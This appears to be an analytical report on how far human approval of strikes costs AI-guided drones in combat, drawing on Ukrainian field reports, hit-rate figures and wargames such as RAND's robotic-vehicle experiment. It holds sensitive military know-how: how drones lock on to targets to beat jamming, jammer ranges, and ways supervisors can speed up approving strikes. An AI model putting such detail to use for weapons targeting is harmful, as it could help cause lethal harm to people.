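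By Swarmer's account, a person still seems to decide what the drones bomb, even if the drones decide which bomber goes first. Its chief executive, Alex Fink, says that either pilots attack by hand once the drones have reached the area, or operators select targets and the drones carry out the attacks (blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026)). SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* likewise reports the company saying that humans approve strikes.

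A Ukrainian officer quoted by the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor said that his unit usually flew three drones together, often one for reconnaissance and two to bomb a trench. Other units had flown up to eight, and tests had reached 25. A mission took three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) and would have taken nine without the software.

These crew sizes suggest that most of the staff savings come from automating the flying and coordination, which cut the crew from nine people to three while a person still authorised the attacks. Dropping the authorisation could remove at most one more person, the operator, and only if nobody was still needed to set the search area or call off the mission. Autonomy does not always save people. Euromaidan Press reports that Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots takes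 more people.

Evidence about combat results is thinner. One unit had used Swarmer's system more than a hundred times in a year, according to TechUkraine, but that figure doesn't show how many strikes hit their targets. In The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an operator with the call sign Samosud said a system called Pasika had been highly effective at stopping massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for drones flown singly. Pasika's drones fly to an area and circle there until they receive orders to strike targets that the operator has identified. This is one user's judgement, with no figures, but a queue of strikes awaiting approval ought to do the most harm during a massed assault.

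One battalion using a similar system for cargo, not strikes, doubled its deliveries within a month after it began controlling drones in groups, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The operator flies each drone by hand only in the last minutes of its flight. Other things may also have changed that month, but the result fits the bomber example, since the journey had taken up most of the operator's time.

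Drone swarms are not yet in large-scale use, the deputy commander of Ukraine's armed forces told AFP in May 2026, and the head of The Fourth Law, a company that makes drones more autonomous, called them "completely overrated" (blue News). RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* also says Ukraine has not used swarms on any meaningful scale, but warns against concluding that they have no value. According to SAN, early missions overloaded the drones' networks, so human attention was not the only limit on the size of the groups. Nobody appears to have published results for the same groups attacking without human approval.

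### When targets outnumber reviewers

Hill and Gerras warn that an overloaded supervisor is tempted to approve requests without really checking them, and the queue also shows why. A lone supervisor with five requests a minute can cut the average wait from 50 seconds to under 4 by spending 5 seconds on each decision instead of 10. This shortens the wait nearly as much as hiring a second person would, costs nothing, and looks efficient in the records. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to software's recommendations, makes the shorter check feel safe.

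An army could test whether its supervisors still catch mistakes by adding pictures of known non-targets to the queue and counting how many they approve.

Approving targets in groups could also reduce the number of decisions. A supervisor who took 20 seconds to approve a group of five vehicles could clear 15 vehicles a minute instead of six. This suits a column of tanks on a road, where the vehicles are alike and the supervisor can see them together. It works badly for a mixed column, because the supervisor would give an ambulance only a few seconds of attention.

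Approval by area is a form of pre-authorisation in which one decision can cover, for example, every armoured vehicle in a certain valley for the next half hour. The number of decisions therefore no longer grows with the number of targets.

With triage, the supervisor still decides on each request individually but always takes urgent ones next. If one of the five requests a minute is urgent, the average wait for urgent requests in the same queueing model falls from 50 seconds to 10, while the wait for the others rises from 50 seconds to 60. That is worthwhile if the other targets can wait, as parked lorries can. But a person or software has to sort the requests, and if software does it, its mistakes affect which targets the supervisor sees in time.

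Triage doesn't increase the number of requests a supervisor can clear. If seven requests arrive each minute and the supervisor can clear six, at least one in seven will go unanswered. As with a jammed link, the army has to decide beforehand whether a weapon that gets no answer holds fire or attacks anyway. Holding fire would mean forgoing about 14 per cent of the army's attacks, while attacking anyway would remove supervision just when the supervisor was busiest.

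## What did wargames and simulations find?

Unlike the formulas for delays and queues, wargames include an enemy who is trying to make both worse. Players make each side's decisions, and rules or umpires settle the results. In a simulation, software plays out the fighting, sometimes many thousands of times. Armies use both methods to study weapons that do not exist yet, so someone has to decide beforehand how well those weapons will work.

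### Remote control against full autonomy

RAND, an American research institute, ran the closest thing to a direct contest between human-controlled and fully autonomous weapons. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues rewrote the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include robotic combat vehicles. Players fought two battles between a US company and a Russian one. People operated the American robots by radio in one battle, and the robots were fully autonomous in the other.

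*Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare* (Wallace and Mills, 2021) places the scenario in the Baltic states in the 2030s. The Americans attacked Russians defending a covered and concealed position. Charter 97's *Russia Fails First Robotic Ground Assault*, which retells a Forbes article, lists the American force as 11 robots, four tanks and 11 infantry fighting vehicles.

Three rules limited the remotely operated robots. The control vehicle carrying the operators needed a direct line of sight to its robots, and jamming cut the connection. Each control vehicle could also run only two robots, which kept the Americans from massing them against one position. The Russian players placed backpack jammers before the battle. According to RAND's analysts, quoted by Charter 97, the jammers "substantially limited" the use of the robots, and the need for a clear link slowed the American advance. The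 robots kept stopping and starting, and Russian fire knocked them out.

In the autonomy game, the robots could find, identify and attack targets without human help. According to RAND's report, as quoted by Wallace and Mills, the robots "never failed to do what the players wanted".

Tarraf and colleagues conclude that remotely operated robots had "distinct disadvantages that were easily exploitable", compared with both fully autonomous robots and crewed vehicles. A tank crew also decides on every shot at human speed, so the comparison with crewed vehicles suggests that the robots' disadvantages came from the radio link between the operator and the gun rather than from the operator's slowness.

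The game therefore compared remote control (R) with full autonomy (A) and had no supervised autonomy (S) in between. A robot that drove itself and asked permission to fire would have suffered less from the same rules:

| Rule in the remote-control game | Robot that a person drives and aims | Robot that drives itself and asks before firing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control vehicle needs line of sight | Stops behind a hill or wood | Keeps moving, and can ask once it is back in view |
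| Jamming cuts the connection | Stops | Keeps moving and watching, but cannot get permission |
| Two robots per control vehicle | Two | Probably more, since the crew only answers requests |

How much less it would have suffered depends on the jammers. If they had blocked the link throughout the attack, the supervised robots would have arrived on time but been unable to shoot. A commander could have avoided this by authorising fire in advance on armoured vehicles inside the Russian position. Such an order would have suited this game because the Russian company stayed where it was, which Tarraf and colleagues attribute to the game's limited reconnaissance and artillery.

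Remote control also gave the Russians a valuable target. Keller (2021), chief editor of *Military & Aerospace Electronics*, points out in a short article on the game that knocking out a crewed control vehicle effectively disables its robots. The game's rules assigned two robots to each control vehicle, so one good shot could take three machines out of the battle. Supervised robots would have the same weakness unless another crew could take over their requests.

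### Did the rules decide the result?

Wallace, an army major, and Mills, a civilian at the army's vehicle research centre, both worked on robotic vehicles. They argue that the gap between the robots' abilities in the two games made the result "little more than a forgone conclusion". They were mainly responding to David Axe, who had written in Forbes that armies should "go with human beings or self-steering 'bots" rather than compromise between them.

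Wallace and Mills wanted the army to field remotely operated robots without waiting for full autonomy. They argued that soldiers need years of practice to use new equipment well. The US Army, for example, first used night-vision devices early in the Vietnam War but took decades to master them. They added that robots in ordinary units would produce data for improving the software, and that until robots arrive, soldiers will keep doing the most dangerous jobs, such as clearing obstacles under fire.

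They are right about the autonomy game. If robots cannot fail, players never see the harm that can result when no one is there to stop them. But RAND's rule limiting the remotely operated robots was realistic, and it almost exactly matched conditions in a trial at Fort Irwin, California. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, five soldiers rode in one vehicle to control two robots, with one soldier driving and a team of two operating each robot. The vehicle had to stay close enough to keep the radio link, which put the soldiers nearer to danger than the army wanted.

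The link between robot and operator also caused trouble in September 2021 at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where an infantry battalion with two robotic vehicles fought a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. Smaller experiments had involved the radio traffic of a platoon or a company, but here a brigade and a battalion were both transmitting, and the network became heavily congested, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Army soldiers fight with, and against, robotic vehicles in training*. Wallace, who led the army's work on robotic combat vehicles, said that the link would be the "limiting factor" for combat effectiveness. He had been one of the RAND game's main critics a few months earlier, but this view was close to the game's main finding.

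The robots were still useful. Two of them, operated by five soldiers, blocked a road junction, a job that would normally take a platoon of about 36. On reconnaissance, a robot drove down a road until the other side shot at it, and the battalion then called in fire on the shooters. RAND's players had also used their robots as armed scouts and often explicitly as bait, a role that doesn't require permission to fire.

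Soldiers of the 101st delayed a mission for three hours because they heard the loud buzzing of a small drone tied by a cable to one of the robots. They thought an enemy drone was patrolling the area, but it was hovering in one place. This effect of the machines would have been hard to write into the rules of a game.

Project Origin, the team behind these vehicles, took them to another exercise in 2022, at the army's training centre in Germany. The vehicles did well enough that the army began to think about how to defeat such robots, according to Breaking Defense (2022). This is encouraging for human-controlled machines but offers little evidence about fully autonomous ones, because the army's experimental robots were largely remote-controlled.

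Players in RAND's game fought each version only once, so luck could have affected the comparison, and they had already practised with robots by the time they played the autonomy version. In the journal version of the report, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) call the AI capabilities "postulated" and note that the US Army does not currently envision vehicles that attack without human intervention. They mainly wanted to find out whether a wargame could represent such vehicles and help soldiers and engineers agree on what to build. The game is reasonable evidence that a fragile radio link is a serious handicap, but not evidence about how requiring human approval affects combat performance.

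### "If we slow the AI to human speed"

A more direct claim about human approval came from System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), a DARPA and US Army programme. It simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with large numbers of highly autonomous drones and ground robots. The idea was to give a swarm a mission and let it organise itself, recognise targets and deal with them.

On a panel at an Army Futures Command conference in 2020, an expert on the programme said that sending someone a picture of the target and waiting for them to press a button takes "an eternity at machine speed". He also said, "If we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose." The conference's rules barred reporters from naming him. Breaking Defense, which reported the remarks, gives no figures for wins or losses in the simulations and doesn't compare runs with and without approval.

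The expert did report as a finding that "the humans constantly want to interrupt" the machines. This is a real problem, but it is separate from the effect of requiring human approval to fire. A commander who keeps changing a swarm's orders can spoil an attack even if the swarm needs no permission to fire. Waiting until the swarm has found a target and then approving or rejecting the attack interrupts it much less. An army could train its officers not to meddle and still require them to approve attacks.

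The reporter also stated the claim more firmly than the panellist had. The panellist's sentence began with "if", but the reporter wrote that an AI that needs approval simply will be beaten to the draw by one that does not. That may well be true when two machines see each other at the same moment and are equally ready to shoot. It is much less likely when one side has found the other first, or when the target is a parked lorry.

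The simulation may have favoured full autonomy. Breaking Defense notes that AI could carry out such missions only in a "radically simplified" simulated world. If the simulated software can always tell a tank from a tractor, a human reviewer has no mistakes to catch. Review then only adds delay, so removing the reviewer is bound to improve the simulated results. Whether it would help in a real battle depends on how often the software is wrong and how often the reviewer notices.

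The panellists also said that software can find unexpected tactics by trial and error. A senior army scientist described watching it discover "some very tricky and interesting tactics". Another researcher, whose team had run hundreds of thousands of virtual fights, said one of the main lessons was not to expect the software to behave like a person. According to the article, most of the strange tactics fail, but a few are very good.

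A tactic that works in a simulator may fail in the field because the simulator leaves out conditions such as mud, smoke or an enemy who has seen the tactic before. A tactic that does work in the field doesn't necessarily require full autonomy, since an officer can approve the targets and let software control the manoeuvres.

SESU's set-up could have measured how requiring human approval affects combat results. The same soldiers could have fought the same battles three times, once free to interrupt at any time, once able only to approve or refuse attacks, and once with no control after launch. A difference between the second and third sets of results would be evidence on whether supervised weapons lose. The remark at the conference is an informed opinion about that difference from someone who had watched many simulated fights.

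### Robot forces with people in command

Several other games gave one side far more autonomous machines but kept people in command of them. In September 2019, the army's Maneuver Battle Lab at Fort Benning, Georgia, simulated nearly a dozen attacks by a platoon of 40 on a company of about 120. Breaking Defense's *AI & Robots Crush Foes In Army Wargame* (2019) reports that the army would normally give such a task to a battalion of more than 600. The platoon did badly without robots, but with dozens of drones and ground robots it repeatedly won without losing a soldier.

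The platoon's commander, Captain Philip Belanger, gave the machines an area to go to and they found their own way. The machines let the platoon see and attack the enemy from 5,000 metres instead of about 500. At first, the drones flew ahead, found the defenders and had to wait for the slower ground robots, which gave the defenders time to prepare. After two or three attempts, the players learned to send everything in together. Belanger said that with practice they built in more control measures and "more of … a human in the loop".

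Human control increased while results improved, the opposite of what one would expect from the SESU expert. Practice is probably the main reason for the improvement, and nobody tried the same attacks with less human control. But the platoon won easily without giving up control of its robots.

The size of the victory is less informative, partly because the defenders could not shoot down drones, whereas Russian troops, for example, probably could. The platoon also depended on an AI system to turn the robots' sensor data into one clear picture, but that system did not exist. A neutral team of people read the data instead and sent the players summaries by text message, so the game in effect tested a force with very good software that included human judgement.

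A much larger comparison came from CSBA, a Washington think tank working for DARPA. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) describes three wargames, set in about 2035, in which two US teams had forces of roughly equal strength. The traditional team had a few expensive ships, aircraft and army units that each do many jobs. The "mosaic" team had many small, cheaper units, a lot of them uncrewed, which could combine differently for each task.

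A commander on the mosaic team described the tasks and the acceptable risk to planning software, which offered three plans. The commander could choose one, or change the orders and ask for new plans, but could not write a plan from scratch. The traditional team's officers made their plans by hand.

In the hardest game, the teams had to attack missile launchers, radars and air defences in East Africa. Both chose to strike many targets at once. The mosaic team reached its objectives in two of the game's three phases, while the traditional team was still trying to destroy the missile launchers in the third. The mosaic team lost more units, but its losses were worth less than a third as much as the traditional team's.

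People on the winning side approved every plan, so the result is weak evidence against supervision in general. It better supports pre-authorisation, because one approval covered everything a team wanted to do in the next two to six hours. The approvals may not have been very thoughtful, though. Clark and colleagues say that participants tended to accept the software's plans "without significant question or analysis", partly because the game gave them few details to question.

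In the third game, the traditional team's returning players also sped up by leaving tactical details to the human commanders below them, and the gap in the number of simultaneous actions narrowed. When losses mounted, the team went back to planning tactics itself. Its fifth turn took so long that it had no time left to plan a sixth. Some of the mosaic team's speed therefore came from delegating decisions, which an army can do without giving them to a machine.

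Clark and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations for the result. The mosaic team had more people in total. The enemy followed a script, although the umpires could change it. Clark and colleagues also assumed that engineers had already solved the problems of supply, communications, machine planning and autonomous vehicles. These are large assumptions for a force made of small machines that need fuel, repair and a working network. The games also compared two whole forces that differed in equipment and planning methods, and did not vary who decided to fire.

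Games at Marine Corps University did have a live enemy. Jensen and Paschkewitz (2019), in *Mosaic Warfare*, describe 12 battles in which different players had to delay a Russian-style motorised rifle brigade that outnumbered them five to one. In six battles they had a conventional Marine battalion, and in the other six a force of similar strength that was half uncrewed. The players with uncrewed weapons sent them out as skirmishers to circle the enemy and attack in pulses, and each time the enemy formation lost key systems and broke into smaller pieces. The article does not give the losses or describe how the six conventional battles ended. Paschkewitz was not a neutral judge of the idea, because he also managed the CSBA study for DARPA.

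Another series of 30 one-hour games moved the fight into a city and added jamming, false signals and communication relays. On each side, a team of two to five officers controlled a company. Giving these small teams more uncrewed systems tended to overwhelm them, as the fan-out arithmetic would predict. Teams that could not cope went back to conventional tactics and lost heavily in fights for buildings.

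The teams that did best usually included a specialist in electronic warfare or communications. They gave extra radio relays to their main attack and used their machines to jam the enemy's artillery. Some copied their headquarters' radio signals elsewhere so the enemy could not tell which was real. The human commanders were in real danger of being overloaded, but adding the right specialist seems to have helped a great deal. Nobody tested whether removing the commanders from the firing decision would have helped more.

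### What officers preferred

A team at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, led by Deane-Peter Baker and David Kilcullen, studied control more directly. They tested how ethical limits on autonomous weapons would affect fighting in cities, first in a matrix game, in which players say what they want to do and argue why it should work, and then in live trials. In scenarios set in 2035, Australian forces with varying equipment and rules of engagement faced a very capable enemy with autonomous weapons.

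The Australian Army Research Centre's *Can the Robots Save the City?* found that future forces would prefer semi-autonomous weapons with a person in the loop when circumstances allow, but that fully autonomous weapons would be "extremely valuable" in some situations, particularly high-intensity combat. It presents this as a strong but preliminary result. The finding fits the argument about time, since officers want a human to decide when there is time but expect some disadvantage from insisting on it when there isn't.

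A matrix game is useful for collecting such judgements, but it is a poor way to measure the loss. If the players and umpires believe that autonomous weapons are faster and work reliably, they will argue from that belief and the result will reflect it. The published summary reports no hit rates or casualties that would show how large the advantage was.

Enemy players in the game rated targets with an identifiable human element more highly than machines. As autonomous weapons spread, the people who remain become more valuable targets. RAND's control vehicles had the same weakness, and so does any supervisor near the front. It would matter less for a supervisor working from a basement hundreds of kilometres away, provided the communications link holds.

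Tighter rules on the use of force also made players more careful with artillery. They looked for other ways to achieve the same effect, including robots. For example, they could send a robot into a building instead of destroying it with a shell. But that benefit comes from sending a machine in place of a shell or a soldier, and the machine could still wait for permission to shoot.

### When designers set the machine's reliability

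Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, argue that using wargames as forecasts is a misuse. The three work at the US Naval War College and defend umpires and discussion against pressure to let software settle results. They write that a model is only as good as its data and assumptions, and that data about future wars is "incomplete and speculative". They also say that players can dispute an umpire's ruling that a missile missed, but tend to accept the same ruling from a computer.

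Their point applies especially to autonomous weapons, because software reliability is the least certain number in the game and one of the most important. An invented example shows how much the result depends on it.

Suppose an army sends out 100 robots to attack one target each. With remote control, jamming and terrain leave 70 of them with a working link, and their operators make no mistakes. Supervised robots need the link only briefly, so 90 get an answer. All 100 fully autonomous robots attack. The software picks the right target with probability p. Otherwise it picks something that costs the army as much as a hit gains, such as one of its own vehicles. Human supervisors stop four out of five wrong attacks and allow all the right ones. The score is right hits minus wrong ones:

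- Remote control: 70
- Supervised autonomy: 90 × (p − 0.2 × (1 − p))
- Full autonomy: 100 × (p − (1 − p))

| Share of targets the software gets right | Remote control | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| 95% | 70 | 85 | 90 |
| 90% | 70 | 79 | 80 |
| 80% | 70 | 68 | 60 |

With perfect software, full autonomy does best and remote control does worst. When the software is right 80 per cent of the time, remote control does best and full autonomy does worst. Full autonomy beats supervised autonomy only if the software is right more than about 89 per cent of the time. RAND's autonomy game corresponds to the top row, which assumes perfect software. The same is probably true of many simulations in which the software knows what every object is.

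The supervisor's reliability matters just as much. If supervisors approve everything, they stop no errors and only reduce the number of hits, so full autonomy beats supervised autonomy in every row. If they also refuse some correct targets, supervision does worse still. Honest designers can therefore build games with opposite results, because full autonomy will win if the designer believes supervisors are careless and lose if the designer believes the software is error-prone.

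Sponsors also influence which questions a game covers. Helsing, a German strike-drone maker, organised a game about a Russian attack on the Baltic states, according to UNITED24 Media. It did not take part in the simulation, but says it could deliver around 12,000 of its HX-2 drones to Lithuania by the end of the year. A customer deciding whether to buy them would mainly want to know what that many drones could do, not how each human approval affects their performance.

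Games are better at showing how people behave. RAND's players used robots as bait without being told to, and the Marine officers found out for themselves that they needed a radio specialist. Compton and colleagues cite Admiral Nimitz, who said that the Naval War College's games before the Second World War had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except kamikaze attacks. An enemy facing autonomous weapons will also look for methods that nobody has thought of, and a scripted enemy cannot find them.

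Games can also show how reliable the software would have to be. A designer could use several error rates to run the third game that RAND did not run, in which robots drive themselves but ask before firing. Live opponents could jam the link and set out decoys. The designer could then record the error rate at which players who had been sending out fully autonomous robots began to ask for the approval step back.

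## How much of the gain from AI-guided drones in Ukraine comes from removing the human?

Soldiers and manufacturers in Ukraine can report how often AI-guided drones hit in combat, whereas wargame designers have to guess how reliable a weapon's software will be. The fullest figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. It puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 per cent with it.

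In these attacks a person normally chose the target and the software only steered the drone into it, so even a gap that wide is poor evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

### How a drone finishes an attack by itself

Most of these systems are add-ons, consisting of a small computer, and often a camera, that a unit fits to an ordinary FPV drone. CSIS describes the widely used VGI-9 and a module from The Fourth Law. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes the Underdog, made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. An attack with any of them goes roughly like this:

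1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by hand, watching its video.
2. The pilot finds a target, marks it on the screen with the help of an enlarged picture, and flips a switch.
3. The software locks on. It follows the marked object from one video frame to the next and keeps the drone heading for it. In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm tracks the target, another handles the flying, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.
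4. The radio link may now drop because of a jammer or a hill, but the software doesn't need it. If the link survives, the pilot can still adjust the drone's path, and with the Underdog can take back control.
5. The drone flies itself into the target.

The pilot has to mark the target before the jamming gets too strong. A Ukrainian deputy minister said at a forum that Janes covered that operators usually do so from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range at which Russian tactical jammers tend to work. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment out to about 200 or 300 metres, according to CSIS. A drone diving at 100 km/h needs about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, and a pilot who loses the link for that long will usually miss.

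Automatic steering helps even where nobody is jamming. CSIS mentions signal delays of two to three seconds. A lorry at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time. Hills and buildings can also block a drone's signal as it descends. FPV drones are hard to fly manually, but soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day.

The New York Times describes an attack near the Russian border that shows the benefit of AI guidance. A pilot had sent two ordinary drones against warehouses where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding, and jammers stopped both. A second pilot, call sign Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa's navigator checked the picture against a map and agreed that they had the right building, and Lipa flipped the switch that let the drone guide itself. The Bumblebee lost its link on the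 way down but still hit the building's wall.

### Fifteen drones or two

Several CSIS interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the 10 to 20 and 70 to 80 per cent figures. Frontline operators said that cheap piloted FPV drones usually succeed in 10 to 15 per cent of missions, and that even highly skilled operators typically reach only 30 to 50 per cent. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

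Manufacturers' claims for AI guidance are in the same range as CSIS's figure. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee advertises a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent, according to DroneXL's (2026) summary of the New York Times investigation. Schmidt's Merops, an interceptor for Shahed drones, has reached "as high as 95%" according to Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister. That sounds like a best result rather than an average, and a drone against the sky is easier to track than a truck under trees.

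If each drone hits with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n drones all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses this to work out how many drones an army needs for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit. The costs assume an invented price of $500 for the drone. They add $150 for the guidance, which is what Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Ukraine's defence technology accelerator Brave1, estimates for a simple system in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. (The Fourth Law's module costs about $50 to $100.)

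| | Success rate | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit | Average drones per hit | Average cost per hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical pilot | 15% | 15 | 6.7 | $3,300 |
| Skilled pilot | 40% | 5 | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| AI guidance | 75% | 2 | 1.3 | $870 |

CSIS estimates that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine, which is about the average number needed per hit at a success rate of 12 per cent. The table may overstate the pilots' chances of a hit, because failures are not fully independent. A jammer beside the target that stopped the first drone can also stop the fifteenth.

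AI guidance improves much less on skilled pilots than on typical ones. Its hit rate of 75 per cent is five times a typical pilot's 15 per cent, but not quite twice a skilled pilot's 40 per cent. Compared with a skilled pilot, it cuts the cost per hit by less than a third. Much of the software's benefit therefore comes from replacing pilot skill. That is valuable to an army that loses pilots faster than it can train them, but the gain comes from automating the flying.

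At these prices, the module also pays for itself if it raises the success rate from 15 per cent to just under 20. An army would be right to buy it even if the true benefit were a small fraction of the advertised one, so large orders are not evidence that the advertised figures are accurate.

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a small share of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reports an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. If half the drones in a force of constant size became three or four times as likely to hit, the total number of hits would rise to 2 or 2.5 times its previous level, far less than the "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" that the article claims. In December 2025, The New York Times reported that drones under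 full human control were still far more abundant.

### Who chose the target

According to CSIS, decisions to engage "remain squarely in the human domain". Ukraine's defence ministry made the same claim in 2026, and the New York Times knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission.

CSIS uses the phrase "fully autonomous strike" for a dive in which the pilot does nothing after lock-on, and it describes such a drone as flying on without a human in the loop. This loose wording makes the human's role easy to miss. Nobody can call the drone back once the link is lost, but a person made the key decision a few seconds earlier by approving the attack on that specific target.

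Remote control (R) is about 15 per cent and supervised autonomy (S) is about 75 per cent, a gain (S − R) of about 60 points. The figures include no value for full autonomy (A), so we cannot calculate A − S, the further gain from removing the person.

The hit rate of supervised drones limits one part of the possible gain from removing the person. If 75 out of 100 supervised drones hit, removing the person cannot add more than 25 hits per 100 drones. It would probably add far fewer, because a lost lock, a blurred camera or a net around the vehicle would still cause a miss. The hit rate could even fall if the software picked the wrong objects.

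Removing the person could still help in ways that the hit rate per drone doesn't measure. One operator might be able to send out more drones. A drone that can find its own targets would also still have some use if it lost its link before finding one, whereas a drone with only terminal guidance would have nothing to lock on to.

### Reasons to doubt the 75 per cent

"Success rate" can mean hits per launch or hits per lock-on. Suppose 100 drones take off, 40 crash or lose their link before the pilot finds a target, and the other 60 lock on, of which 45 hit. The success rate is 45 per cent of launches but 75 per cent of lock-ons. CSIS's "target engagement success rate" could mean either, and the Bumblebee pamphlet's figure may well count only drones that had already locked on.

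Drone losses on the way to the target can be large. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that units struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target. If people calculate success rates per launch for piloted drones but per target lock for AI-guided ones, part of the gap arises because the AI-guided rate leaves out drones lost before lock.

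A "hit" can also mean something other than destroying the target. CSIS explains that Ukrainian forces expect the software to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily the part where a hit would destroy it. Lipa's Bumblebee hit an outside wall, and nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone, though it may still have forced the Russians to move, which was half the purpose of the attack.

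Technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control, while CSIS gives AI-enhanced weapons a much higher success rate than skilled pilots. These claims can both be right, because a good pilot with clear video can aim for a weak spot that the software would miss, but the pilot's success rate also includes all the flights in which the pilot lost the video.

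The choice of targets also biases the figures, and the bias can go in either direction. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting works best on fixed, valuable targets 40 to 120 kilometres away, such as radars and jamming stations. If crews save the software for those, it will look good. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the 13th Khartiia Brigade, said that these systems are most useful when a target is already burning and easy to see. In one attack on a hidden vehicle, his unit switched the AI on only after the first hit.

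In other cases, crews use AI guidance because other methods have failed. One crew used the Bumblebee after two piloted drones had missed. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot called Mex, who said there was "absolutely no way" he could have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance. Results from such attacks would understate what the software can do in typical conditions. Without records of which drone was sent after which target, we can't tell which bias is larger.

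Most of the people who supply the numbers stand to gain from them, since manufacturers want orders and officers want equipment. The agreement among CSIS's interviewees is somewhat reassuring, but people in the same industry hear and repeat the same figures, so several interviewees may be relying on one source. Good results are also more likely than bad ones to become public. In April 2026, DW asked the German company Helsing for the hit rate of its HX-2 drone. Helsing gave no figure, saying that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. The crew DW visited was having trouble launching them.

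None of these sources describes a control group. A unit could easily arrange one, because a pilot with an Underdog can finish an attack by hand or let the software do it. The unit could toss a coin before each flight to choose the method, and record every launch, including those in which the pilot never found a target. A few hundred flights would give a much better estimate of S − R than any number of interviews.

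### What crews complained about in 2025

Many people who had used the software were unimpressed. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concluded in June 2025 that neither side had used AI drones at scale. It quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer that had been testing drones with machine vision for almost two years and called the technology "raw" and mediocre on the drones used near the front. These drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Russia also had difficulties. In one video from early 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

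Crews told Euromaidan Press much the same later that year. Bohdan, a pilot with the 110th Mechanized Brigade, said the software handled moving targets badly, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. Volkov said trees confused it, and that it could mistake the metallic glint of a puddle for a vehicle. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former head of Ukraine's AI committee, thought that fibre-optic drones, which trail a control cable and can't be jammed, had turned out far more effective.

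Some of the bad reputation of AI-guided drones came from bad products. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the drone software company Twist Robotics, says the drones were first used on a large scale in Ukraine in March 2024. He says another company then began selling cheap do-it-yourself kits without any training. Units set them up wrongly, the guidance didn't work, and by June most of the interest had gone. Sakharchuk is describing a competitor, but his account suggests that some early failures had more to do with installation and training than with the limits of the technology.

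### How far 2026 answered them

Developers were already working on moving targets. In the summer of 2025, NORDA showed The New York Times a field test in which an SUV tried to evade an Underdog drone. The drone kept closing in, and the test pilot had to take back control each time to avoid a crash. The test was easy, held in daylight and at low speed, with no other cars and nothing to block the view. But the software could now chase a vehicle, and its range had grown from 400 metres to 2,000.

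*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a harder test in 2026. Seven companies each had up to three attempts. Their drones had to fly two kilometres, pick up a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required two hits out of three. This result directly answers the manufacturer's claim a year earlier that these drones had trouble with moving targets and could not recognise anything at 500 metres.

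The trial doesn't establish a hit rate, though. If a drone hits with probability p and needs at least two hits in three attempts to pass, its chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³. A drone that hits half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and one that hits three times out of four has an 84 per cent chance. If all seven drones had a true hit rate of 60 per cent, six or more would pass about one time in four. Six passes are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from roughly 60 to 90 per cent. The ministry doesn't mention any jamming during the test or any human pilots flying the same course for comparison.

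The ministry adds that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. This settles the doubt about scale, but the increase could come from using ten times as many drones, without any improvement in the software.

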